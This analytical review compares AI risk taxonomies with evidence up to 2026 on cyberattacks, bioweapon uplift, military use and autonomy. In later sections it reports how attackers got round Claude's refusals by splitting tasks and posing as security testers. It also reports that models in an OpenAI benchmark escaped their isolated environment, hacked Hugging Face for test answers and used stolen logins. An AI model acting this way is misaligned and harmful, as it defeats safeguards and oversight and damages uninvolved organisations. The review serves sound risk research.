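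It is unfair to call cyber risk a blind spot for the DeepMind team, if the term means failing to see something in plain view. The team listed the risk, labelled it "anticipated", and relied on OpenAI's analysis of Codex, the best evidence available. Khlaaf and colleagues say that the taxonomy's risks from code generation derive from that work. The team's mistake was to omit OpenAI's tests, which supported the "anticipated" label.

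For chemical and biological weapons, the term is fairer, but it applies to much of the field, not just the taxonomists. No publication available in summer 2021 reported testing whether a language model could help make such a weapon, and Hendrycks and colleagues wrote only a few words on weapons of any kind. The drug-design experiment changed this in March 2022. Researchers usually submit conference papers months before they appear, so the DeepMind team may have had time only for a late addition. A sentence would have been enough, and they had already included risks based on evidence from technologies other than language models. Instead, they cut the line about weapons software. A month later, Khlaaf and colleagues warned that a more advanced code model might help "malicious laymen" build complex aerospace, nuclear or defence technologies.

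The DeepMind team knew about autonomy risk, since some of them had helped write Kenton's paper, but they seem to have missed the misalignment result in the Codex paper. Although the effect was small and appeared in a programming tool, Chen and colleagues had measured it in a language model, which was all that DeepMind's "observed" label required.

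## What a comparison of 74 risk frameworks shows

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) collects 74 documents that classify AI risks, extracts 1,725 risks from them, and sorts these under one set of headings, so that readers can compare what different teams covered. This larger sample helps show whether the DeepMind team's choices were unusual for their time, which a few papers cannot do.

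### How the repository works

Slattery and colleagues, most of them at MIT or the University of Queensland, searched academic databases in April 2024, followed up citations and consulted experts. This produced 17,288 records. Two reviewers screened titles and abstracts with software that learned from their decisions and put the most promising records first, so they could stop before reaching the end. They kept 43 documents and, by the end of 2025, had added 31 more from recommendations.

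The repository included only documents that offered a broad classification of AI risks, which ruled out papers about a single kind of risk. It has only three of the nine main publications of 2021 and 2022: DeepMind's two taxonomies and the review by Shelby and colleagues. It does not include "Stochastic Parrots" or the Stanford survey.

The team sorted the risks by cause and by kind of harm. The cause covers whether a person or an AI system brings about the harm, whether it is intentional, and whether it happens before or after release. The kinds of harm are grouped into seven domains, divided into 24 subdomains. A reviewer took each risk as originally worded and put it in the one subdomain that fitted best. A document counts as covering a subdomain if at least one of its risks went there. About 13% of the 1,725 risks were too vague to place or were not really risks. Two documents had no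 risks the team could place, so the percentages of documents are out of 72.

### Who covered what

The table below gives the marks for six documents. Two are from 2023: Toby Shevlane and colleagues' plan for testing dangerous capabilities, and *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, a third taxonomy from Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind.

| Document | Subdomains covered, of 24 | Discrimination and toxicity | Privacy | Cyberattacks and weapons | AI system safety |
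|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weidinger and colleagues, 2021 | 13 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Weidinger and colleagues, 2022 | 13 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Shelby and colleagues | 10 | Yes | Yes | No | Nothing |
| Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022 | 6 | No | No | Yes | Misaligned goals; dangerous capabilities |
| Shevlane and colleagues, 2023 | 2 | No | No | Yes | Dangerous capabilities |
| Weidinger and colleagues, 2023 | 15 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Misaligned goals |

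DeepMind's first two taxonomies were broader than most. The median document covers eight subdomains, and the broadest covers 20. The DeepMind taxonomies do not cover 11 subdomains, including all six in the domain of AI system safety.

That domain is now the most common of the seven, covered by 78% of documents. The figure overstates interest in autonomy risk, though, because the most common subdomain, at 56%, is lack of capability or robustness. This is when a system fails at the job it was built for, the kind of harm that Raji and colleagues wanted people to consider first. The subdomain closest to autonomy risk, AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones, is covered by 49% of documents, and dangerous capabilities by 26%.

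Cyberattacks and weapons share a subdomain, which 60% of the documents cover. Only unfair discrimination is more common, at 63%. Privacy appears in 56% of the documents and environmental harm in 38%. Most documents that cover cyberattacks and weapons do so briefly. The subdomain accounts for only 5% of all the risks, or about two entries per document that covers it. Toxic content accounts for 8% of the risks, but only a third of the documents cover it, so it has five or more entries per document that does.

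Of the 16 documents from 2022 or earlier, nine (56%) cover cyberattacks and weapons, and 11 (69%) cover misaligned goals. Of the 56 later ones, 34 (61%) cover cyberattacks and weapons, and 24 (43%) cover misaligned goals. DeepMind's team listed cyberattacks and weapons, as most documents up to 2022 did, but left out misaligned goals, which most of them covered.

This comparison is rough because sixteen documents is a small sample, and almost all the others in it are about AI in general or about artificial general intelligence, where misaligned goals are an obvious topic. Even so, these figures suggest that people who classified AI risks were writing about AI systems escaping control, but mostly not in work on language models.

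In 2018, Brundage and colleagues noticed that researchers on AI and society paid more attention to unintended harms than to deliberate attacks. The repository now covers both equally, with 35% of risks described as intentional and 35% as unintentional. The rest are unclear or could be either.

### How far to trust the marks

DeepMind's two short entries and the longer argument by Hendrycks and Mazeika get the same mark for cyberattacks and weapons, because the marks don't measure depth. The two risks also share a subdomain, so the rows for 2021 and 2022 look identical even though the DeepMind team had dropped weapons from the heading in between. Finding out which frameworks cover weapons but not cyberattacks requires reading the documents themselves.

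A document can also cover a risk and still have a blank for it, because each risk could go in only one subdomain. The paper by Shevlane and colleagues has no mark for misaligned goals, yet Slattery and colleagues cite it several times when describing that subdomain. The reviewer presumably placed all the relevant passages under dangerous capabilities.

One person sorted each risk and discussed it with the team where necessary. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that two people working independently would have made fewer errors, and that they have not tested whether outsiders would sort the risks the same way. A difference of a few percentage points, such as the one between discrimination and cyberattacks, therefore means very little. Neither DeepMind taxonomy has any marks for AI system safety, and this finding is more reliable because the DeepMind team said they were leaving such risks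 out.

### The gaps in catastrophe-centred lists

Hendrycks and Mazeika's eight hazards fit into six subdomains. Weaponization falls under cyberattacks and weapons, enfeeblement under loss of human agency, eroded epistemics under loss of a shared reality, and value lock-in under concentration of power. The other four fall under misaligned goals and dangerous capabilities. None of the eight falls under discrimination, toxic content, privacy, fraud, job losses or environmental damage.

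*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Thomas Woodside (2023), also covers six subdomains. Unlike the 2022 paper, it covers disinformation and surveillance, but it still omits discrimination and privacy. In 2023, by contrast, Weidinger and colleagues partly filled their largest gap by adding misaligned goals.

If a limited scope excuses the omissions in the DeepMind team's list, it also excuses those in Hendrycks and Mazeika's, but anyone who uses either list as a general checklist will still miss risks. For example, Hendrycks and Mazeika's eight hazards would not prompt a company assessing a hiring tool to check whether it rejects women more often than men.

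Some critics think governments have used the catastrophe lists in this way. In *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, Domínguez Hernández, Krishna and colleagues reviewed 167 papers and sorted the harms in them into 14 categories, according to whether they affect individuals, society or the natural world. They complain that the British government's AI Safety Summit and the G7's Hiroshima process concentrated on catastrophe despite extensive research on discrimination, privacy, exploited labour and the use of natural resources. They call the research behind warnings of human extinction "scant and broadly disputed".

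The repository partly addresses the complaint by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues. Unfair discrimination is the repository's most common subdomain, so researchers who write risk frameworks have not forgotten it. But the complaint is about summits, where a few officials set the agenda and a government can ignore a risk that most researchers list, so both findings can be true.

Only five documents, all from 2024 or 2025, cover multi-agent risks, which arise when AI systems interact with one another. In one example from Slattery and colleagues, driving models trained on American and Indian customs for making way for ambulances blocked the road in 77.5% of test scenarios, although they all shared the goal of clearing it. Neither DeepMind's taxonomies nor the catastrophe-centred ones are marked as covering multi-agent risks.

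### Fitting later risks into DeepMind's taxonomy

Slattery and colleagues based their subdomains on DeepMind's 2022 taxonomy, which they chose because it was comprehensive, had gone through several revisions, and was among the most cited. (By November 2025, Google Scholar had 668 citations for it and 1,106 for the 2021 report, the most of any framework in the repository.) They tried to sort risks from other documents into the taxonomy and changed it where the risks did not fit. This also tested how well DeepMind's taxonomy covered the risks in those documents.

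| Round | Risks sorted | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | A new category for AI capability and safety, with entries on misaligned goals, failures, lack of transparency, AI sentience and lethal autonomous weapons. New entries elsewhere on security weaknesses in AI systems, a polluted information environment, handing essential decisions to AI, races between developers, and failures of governance |
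| Second | Another 100 | Labels reworded to cover more than language models; the separate entry on lethal autonomous weapons disappears |
| Third | The remaining 577 | Misaligned goals divided in two, which gives dangerous capabilities an entry of their own; short definitions added |

(Slattery and colleagues say that the second round added AI welfare and rights, though the version before it already had an entry on AI sentience and rights.)

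The three rounds covered 777 risks. This matches the first release of August 2024, which had about 770 categories of risk from 43 frameworks, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025). The exercise therefore compared DeepMind's taxonomy with what people had written about AI risks up to about mid-2024. It produced 23 subdomains, and the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Updates* (2024) still listed 23 that December. The team added the 24th, multi-agent risks, the following year.

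All six areas of DeepMind's taxonomy survive as domains, with fairly small changes of name and content. Information hazards, for example, became privacy and security. Two years later, after the release of ChatGPT, researchers were still mostly describing harms that DeepMind's taxonomy had covered.

In the first round, the risks that most often failed to fit concerned AI system safety or weaknesses in the AI system that an attacker could exploit. Slattery and colleagues also mention competition between developers and poor governance as common misfits. They do not say how many of the 100 risks failed to fit, so the size of the gaps is unclear.

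The DeepMind team can fairly defend how their taxonomy handled AI system safety, because it was about language models and only 13 of the 74 documents are specifically about large language models. Another 27 don't define what kind of AI they cover. Some of the risks that didn't fit the taxonomy were outside its subject, and the team had deliberately set others aside.

The scope of DeepMind's taxonomy explains its omission of most security weaknesses less well than it explains any other gap in the comparison. People can trick a language model into ignoring its rules or tamper with its training data, and neither attack requires superintelligence or a robot. The Stanford survey had already discussed weaknesses in the models themselves, but the only attacks on a model that DeepMind's taxonomy listed were those that extract private information.

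Weapons returned in the first round, when the 2022 heading about code for cyber security threats became "Use of AI for cyberattacks, weapon development, or mass harm". The final definition includes chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and autonomous weapons. Slattery and colleagues do not explain this change. They may have needed it to fit risks from other documents, but they were also borrowing wording from DeepMind's 2021 report, which had weapons in its heading. The change is therefore weak evidence that dropping weapons in 2022 was a mistake.

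### Military targeting and surveillance

In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) object to the attention policymakers give to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They call this threat hypothetical and argue that the focus on it hides how armed forces already use AI to watch people and choose targets. Heidy Khlaaf had led OpenAI's hazard analysis of Codex two years earlier.

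In response to this concern, a US executive order in October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Khlaaf and colleagues point out that almost no existing model passed the threshold, so the order left out the models that armed forces were already adapting. Others proposed keeping models' parameters secret, but Khlaaf and colleagues reply that an attacker can recover training data just by studying a model's answers.

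Their own concern is personal data. Companies train models on text and images collected from ordinary people, and an army can use this information to find a person, much as advertisers use it to find customers. They argue that nobody knows how to reliably prevent a model from revealing personal data it was trained on. They want developers to remove such data from training sets, and suggest that governments may have to keep military systems separate from commercial models.

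As evidence of harm, Khlaaf and colleagues point to Gaza, where the Israeli military has used the systems Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy. They say these systems rely on personal data and error-prone predictions and have contributed to a large number of civilian deaths. They concede that none of the three is a foundation model. For foundation models, they cite mostly proposals and products: a pitch to the Pentagon for using OpenAI's image generator, and a contractor's advertisement for software that writes targeting reports from public sources. They also cite simulations in which ordinary commercial models often escalated a conflict.

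Neither family of taxonomies handles military use well. In DeepMind's 2021 report, the weapons entry covers malicious users, and the surveillance entry covers governments that spy on or censor their own people. An army that buys a model under contract and uses it as agreed does not fit easily under "malicious use", because it has not broken the developer's rules. In the repository, targeting would be divided between the surveillance and weapons subdomains, so readers cannot tell from the marks which frameworks cover it.

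One good reply to Khlaaf and colleagues is that researchers focused on catastrophe did consider military uses. Hendrycks and Mazeika's account of weaponization includes aerial combat and the control of nuclear weapons, although these researchers missed the less dramatic use of personal data to draw up lists of targets. Another is that the case against language models in targeting was itself largely hypothetical in 2024, because the harm in Gaza came from other kinds of software. The evidence about military use has grown since then, and in 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon were in court after a disagreement about using Claude for autonomous weapons and surveillance.

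The claim that one concern hides another also needs its own evidence. Khlaaf and colleagues show that US policy emphasised one kind of weapon, but not that officials would otherwise have regulated targeting. Governments have reasons unrelated to biology to avoid restricting their own armed forces. The two risks also need different safeguards. A developer can remove names and addresses from training data to limit targeting and also train the model not to explain how to grow a pathogen, but neither safeguard would replace the other.

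### Catastrophe from ordinary harms

Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who co-wrote the 2021 and 2022 DeepMind taxonomies, later questioned the division between ordinary and catastrophic harms. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) cites the 2021 report as an example of work that treats social and existential risks as separate subjects.

A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt event, such as a superintelligent system taking control, that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller harms gradually weaken institutions, markets or public trust, until an event that a healthy society could have survived causes an irreversible collapse. Climate change is similar because no single emission does much damage.

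Kasirzadeh borrows the mechanism from systems analysis, which studies how the parts of a system affect one another. A local disturbance spreads from one part to others, grows as they react, and may push the system past a threshold. For example, if a government increases surveillance, citizens resist, the government responds with more surveillance, and democratic institutions grow weaker with each round.

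The paper illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Fake images and personalised propaganda have made public debate almost impossible. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Surveillance is everywhere, and people have stopped trusting their governments. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and people who no longer believe official information cannot cooperate to restore order. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

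DeepMind's taxonomy has entries for most of the harms Kasirzadeh describes, including disinformation, privacy leaks, surveillance and job losses. If Kasirzadeh is right, the DeepMind team listed many of the causes of a catastrophe without recognising that they could lead to one. The team gave each harm its own entry and wrote little about how one might make another worse. The repository has the same weakness, and Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they could not record interactions between risks.

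Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing its future, so a collapse may not be an existential catastrophe. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more closely connected, citing COVID-19, which spread from one region to disrupt economies everywhere. The pandemic shows that a crisis can spread quickly, but those economies recovered, so it does not show that a global collapse would be permanent. Kasirzadeh mostly asserts that it would be, with little explanation. Kasirzadeh also allows for a weaker version of the scenario, in which the accumulated harm is catastrophic but not existential, and that version is easier to believe.

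The second objection is that nobody could track so many small effects or predict where they would lead. Kasirzadeh replies that the complexity is realistic and is a reason to monitor how harms combine and to look for early signs of instability. But she leaves open where the thresholds lie and what the warning signs would be, and proposes computer simulations as future work. Until someone builds them, almost any social harm could count as a step towards catastrophe, and a government would have no way to tell which to address first.

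Some of the catastrophe-centred researchers had already described gradual routes to catastrophe. Two of Hendrycks and Mazeika's hazards, enfeeblement and eroded epistemics, develop slowly, and Kasirzadeh lists their paper among those that do not necessarily take the decisive view. Even so, Vredenburgh uses the distinction in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle* to argue that many people in the AI safety debate consider too few of the ways an existential threat could arise.

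Accepting the accumulative view would not justify returning to the priorities of 2021. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, small private laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens, and a cyberattack does the final damage. A taxonomy meant to help prevent this would need full entries on both pathogens and cyberattacks, in addition to those on disinformation and jobs.

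## What evidence since 2022 shows about the risks

Of the three risks that the taxonomies treated briefly or left out, cyberattack has by far the most evidence behind it as of late 2026. Some of the evidence comes from tests, which show what a model can do under conditions the testers chose, and the rest comes from incidents involving real people and organisations. The two kinds of evidence need separate treatment because a good test result doesn't mean that anyone will use the ability, and a model can do damage that no test predicted.

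### An espionage campaign in 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, noticed suspicious use of its programming agent, Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a group had used the agent to try to break into about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic was highly confident that the group worked for the Chinese state.

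People chose the targets and built software around Claude that could run an attack with little supervision. By Anthropic's estimate, Claude did 80–90% of the work, from examining a target's systems to sorting the stolen data by its intelligence value. The operators had to make perhaps four to six important decisions per attack. Coding tools had come to need much less human help, as Weidinger and colleagues predicted in 2021, but these attackers handed over most of an operation, not just the writing of malware. Neither DeepMind's taxonomy nor the paper by Kenton and colleagues covered the combination of a malicious user and an independent agent.

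Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse such work. The attackers got round this by splitting the operation into small, innocent-looking tasks and telling Claude it was working for a security company testing a client's defences. Real security companies make the same requests, but monitoring eventually caught the group. Over the following ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it found them and warned the affected organisations, but some of the break-ins had already succeeded.

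Anthropic believes this was the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out without substantial human intervention. The company was describing misuse of its own product, which it also recommends for defence, and it did not name the victims or quantify the damage. Claude sometimes invented login details or reported public information as secret. Somebody had to check its results, so the attackers probably saved less labour than the 80–90% figure suggests. A state intelligence service already employs people who can do this work, so the uplift for such a group lay mostly in speed and in the number of targets it could attack at once.

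### Tests on simulated networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can break into simulated computer networks called "cyber ranges". One of them, The Last Ones, represents a small and weakly defended company. A full attack on it has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that human experts would need 20 hours to complete them. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete the whole attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average.

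AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Earlier ranges had contained a weak path for the model to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that this range had stronger security and no planted route. AISI tested three OpenAI models on it.

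| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of the 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Twelve successes in a row are consistent with a model that fails one time in five. If the model's true success rate is p, the chance of 12 straight successes is p¹², which stays above 5% until p falls below about 0.78. Even an 80% success rate would be a very large change from Codex, which in 2021 was poor at writing even a complete malicious program.

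*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists the many conditions AISI attached to the result. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards. Automatic protection was running on the network, but no person or AI system responded to intrusions. The testers had disabled one security feature because it did not work well in the simulation, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. These conditions made the task easier than attacking a company with the same defences and an alert security team.

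Some other differences between Zero Energy and a real company's network could make real attacks either harder or easier. Real networks are larger and rely on outside cloud services, which the models did not have to deal with. But most also have careless employees and old, neglected systems that an attacker can exploit, and Zero Energy had neither. AISI added that a bigger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could improve the models' results.

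AISI's test shows that a model can break into a fairly well-defended network without human help, for less than a security consultant earns in a day. AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. Constantin reports that AISI considers the results consistent with OpenAI's own rating of both models at its "Critical" threshold for cyber capability.

### The rise in attacks

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's agency for computer security, is one of the best sources on harm outside the laboratory. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 24 November 2026 the agency described a marked rise since September in attacks using software that lets AI agents search for and exploit weaknesses. Security testers had developed such software for defence, but attackers were combining it with cheap open models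 or with access to commercial models bought from illegal resellers. One of these tools was reportedly behind an intrusion at the European Commission in October.

The NCSC also said that the attackers were exploiting no new kinds of weakness, and that the tools gave a typical attacker no abilities that were previously out of reach. It nevertheless called the effect an "uplift in capability", because the agents work faster than people, search exhaustively, learn from failures at once and cost little to run. Being able to try every possible way in at low cost helps an attacker a great deal, even if a person could have tried each one by hand.

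Brundage and colleagues predicted something very similar in 2018. The NCSC also forecast that AI would increase the volume and impact of intrusions up to 2027, mainly by improving existing methods. Both forecasts have held up so far.

The agency thinks good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it has seen, and that they are easy to detect because the agents are noisy. It warned that future tools might be stealthier. Not every organization follows good practice, either. A hospital with old computers and one overworked technician may have been safe mainly because no skilled attacker had time for it, and cheap agents remove that protection.

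The size of the rise is hard to judge because the NCSC gave no count. Three weeks earlier, its chief executive had warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that software companies were by then fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand in a month. Experts had not yet seen a matching increase in exploitation. Both can be true because developers were using AI to find previously unknown flaws, while attackers mostly exploited old ones that organisations had not fixed.

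Cyber risk has therefore moved from "anticipated" to "observed" by any reasonable use of DeepMind's labels. Models pass tests that involve whole networks, and people use them in real attacks. However, the damage so far is smaller than the test results suggest. In November, the NCSC described cheap open models and familiar weaknesses, while the models that solved Zero Energy could do so only when tested without their safeguards.

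### Help with biological weapons

There is no comparable record of incidents for biological weapons, and the evidence comes mostly from studies in which volunteers do related but less dangerous work. Two such studies appeared in February 2026, and their results seem to conflict.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial run in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants were novices, and their tasks resembled parts of the work of producing a virus. One group could use language models and the internet, and the other only the internet. Four of the 77 people with models completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without, so the models made no detectable difference.

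With so few successes in either group, though, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results, they estimated that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62 times, so the models could have slightly reduced the chance of success or considerably increased it.

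In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Calvin Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested people on biology tasks that can be done at a computer, such as answering difficult questions about laboratory problems. Novices with access to language models were about four times as accurate as novices without them. The novices with access also beat experts on three of the four sets of questions that experts had answered. The models often scored higher alone than when novices used them, which suggests that many participants did not know how to use them well.

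The most likely explanation for the difference is that laboratory work requires more than correct answers. A novice also has to handle equipment, notice when something has gone wrong, and repeat a procedure until it works. Bender's warning against inferring broad abilities from test scores applies here. This result may not stay reassuring, because Hong and colleagues tested models from mid-2025, and much stronger ones were available by the end of 2026. Stronger models might also be better at guiding a beginner through practical problems.

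Developers had to decide what to do before either study was available. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards that its policy reserved for models that could substantially help people with basic technical training to obtain chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but could no longer rule it out. In the company's own small trial, people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with Opus 4 scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for those with only the internet. The new safeguards included filters for a narrow range of dangerous requests and stronger protection against theft of the model's parameters.

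Anthropic chose not to wait for clearer evidence because it reasoned that waiting would leave the model unprotected. Critics could call this an expensive response to a hypothetical danger, since a written plan is far from a weapon. Other companies made similar decisions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, notes that several developers added safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. The report also says that it is still hard to tell how far practical obstacles, such as getting materials, would stop an attacker.

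At least one violent incident has involved cruder weapons. In January 2025, police in Las Vegas said that a soldier who blew up a vehicle outside a hotel had used ChatGPT to look for information about explosives. OpenAI replied that the chatbot had given publicly available information along with warnings. If so, ChatGPT may have given him almost no more help than a search engine would have, and the case shows only that people planning violence do consult these models.

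The DeepMind team never mentioned biological weapons, but the evidence since then would justify at least an "anticipated" label. Models can now accurately answer difficult questions about dangerous biology, which might even justify "observed" by the loose standard the team applied to disinformation in 2022. However, that label would again confuse an ability with a harm, and the trial by Hong and colleagues suggests that this ability may not readily lead to harm.

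### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The only weapons DeepMind's 2021 report mentioned were autonomous ones, which it placed in the same area of its taxonomy as illegitimate surveillance. Both were at issue in a 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which had given the company a contract worth up to $200 million in 2025. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused to accept any restrictions.

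Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a different reason for each limit. The company feared for soldiers and civilians because current models were not reliable enough to run weapons without human oversight. On surveillance, it worried that the models would work well, because AI can assemble scattered, individually harmless records into a detailed picture of anyone's life, and do it for a whole population. Weidinger and colleagues had made nearly the same argument in their entry on surveillance.

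Defense officials replied that they had no interest in either use but needed to be free to use the technology for any lawful purpose. An elected government might reasonably object to a supplier writing its military policy. But the officials' position relies on the law to set limits, and the law may not yet address what the models can do.

The government then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that it considers a danger to national security. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, describes two conflicting court rulings. In August a federal court in California found one designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In September a federal appeals court upheld another, made under a different law, by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability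 to influence its own models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

This is a problem for the main safeguard that DeepMind's team proposed against malicious use, which was having the developer control access and monitor users. That works if the developer is more trustworthy than the user and has power over them. Here the user was a government that could punish the developer for trying to impose such controls. Khlaaf and colleagues complained in 2024 that policymakers were neglecting military uses of AI, and the dispute makes their complaint look stronger.

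However, the dispute is weak evidence of actual harm, because it does not show that anyone had used Claude to select and kill people without human approval or to monitor Americans in bulk. It shows only that a government wanted the freedom to use a language model in these ways and that its developer considered the danger serious enough to go to court.

### How long a task a model can finish

An AI system can cause trouble over many steps only if it can keep working for many steps. The research group METR measures this with the "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Thomas Kwa, Ben West and colleagues at METR gave models 170 tasks, mostly in software, and had people do them too. They then fitted a curve to each model's results. If t is the time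 a person needs, h is the model's horizon and β is how steeply its success falls as tasks get longer, the curve has the form:

p(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

When a task's length t equals the model's horizon h, the model has a one-half probability of completing it. In March 2025 the best model had a horizon of about an hour, but it reached an 80% success rate only on tasks that took a person about 15 minutes. These figures imply a β of roughly 1. Such a model would complete a task ten times as long as its horizon about one time in eleven.

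Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours by November 2026, on a new and harder set of tasks. They estimate that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with every seven months in the years before March 2025. The March 2025 and November 2026 figures alone imply a doubling about every four months, but this is approximate because METR changed the tasks in between. If β were still about 1, a 27-hour horizon would mean 80% success on tasks of about seven hours.

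A computer can check the answers to these tasks. METR found that models were much weaker at work that requires judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A plan to escape human control would depend partly on judgement, for instance about whom to deceive and when. By contrast, success at breaking into a computer is easy to check, and models have improved fastest at this kind of work.

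A time horizon measures what a model can do when asked. Autonomy risk also depends on whether the model will do something nobody wanted, which a time horizon does not measure.

### Models that cheated on a test

Evidence on that question arrived in July 2026. OpenAI was testing several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger research prototype, on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking ability (OpenAI, 2026). To measure the models' full ability, it had made them less likely to refuse and left off the filters it uses for the public. The test environment had no direct connection to the internet.

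The models used a large amount of computation to look for a way out of their environment, and they found a previously unknown flaw in software that connected it to the rest of OpenAI's network. Once online, they inferred that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, might have the answers to the test. They then broke into its systems and took the answers from a database. They also used login details found exposed online to get into four accounts at other companies. OpenAI's security staff noticed the activity, and Hugging Face detected it separately and stopped it.

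OpenAI concluded that the models were "hyperfocused" on solving the benchmark. Kenton and colleagues described this behavior, objective gaming, in 2021. In this case, the victims included a company unconnected to the test.

Kenton and colleagues had also worried that an agent might persuade a gatekeeper to give it internet access. These models did not need to persuade anyone because they found a flaw in the controls that kept them offline.

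The episode was a clear case of autonomy risk with no malicious person involved, so the risk now counts as "observed" under DeepMind's labels. Nobody had asked the models to attack Hugging Face, and the isolated environment was meant to prevent this. However, OpenAI had asked the models to hack and had weakened the training that might have held them back, so the case is weak evidence of how a model behaves when someone asks it for help with an ordinary task such as a spreadsheet.

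AISI found another case a week after OpenAI's announcement, when its security team noticed unusual data leaving its own research systems. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, the institute had set models a security challenge 122 times, with access to the open internet and some safety filters off. In 10 of those runs, or about 8%, an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

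Hendrycks and Mazeika worry about losing control of AI, meaning that people could no longer stop or correct a system. Neither incident went that far, since people noticed the activity and shut it down, and OpenAI deactivated the prototype. OpenAI's account describes no attempt by the models to resist this or to preserve themselves. The models did acquire access and accounts because these helped them get a high score, which is a small instance of Hendrycks and Mazeika's argument that power helps with almost any goal. Nothing suggests that the models tried to keep the access or accounts after the test.

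The incidents weaken the argument that developers can safely study dangerous models in closed environments. OpenAI is among the best-equipped companies in the world, and its isolation failed. The case also shows that a model's failure on a test doesn't guarantee that it is safe. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the break-in at Hugging Face in July, but failed every attempt at Zero Energy a few months later. It had a stronger model alongside it during the break-in, and Hugging Face may have been an easier target.

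### The harms that the taxonomies put first

The harms that Weidinger and colleagues labelled "observed" in 2021 still occur, including discrimination, which developers have worked on for years. In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) had ChatGPT write tens of thousands of CVs for people in 54 occupations, changing only the names. It made the women about a year and a half younger than the men on average and gave them less experience. When it rated CVs, it gave the highest scores to older men. The study measured bias in the model and did not follow real hiring decisions. But employers do use such models to screen applicants, and a small bias applied to millions of applications can do a lot of harm that no single applicant can detect.

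*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (European Broadcasting Union and BBC, 2025) is the largest recent check on false information from language models. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters judged about 3,000 answers to questions about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, often missing or misleading sources, and major accuracy problems in 20%. Newer models have since replaced those tested, and the error rates may have changed. But four years after DeepMind's taxonomy, models were still misinforming people in products with built-in web search.

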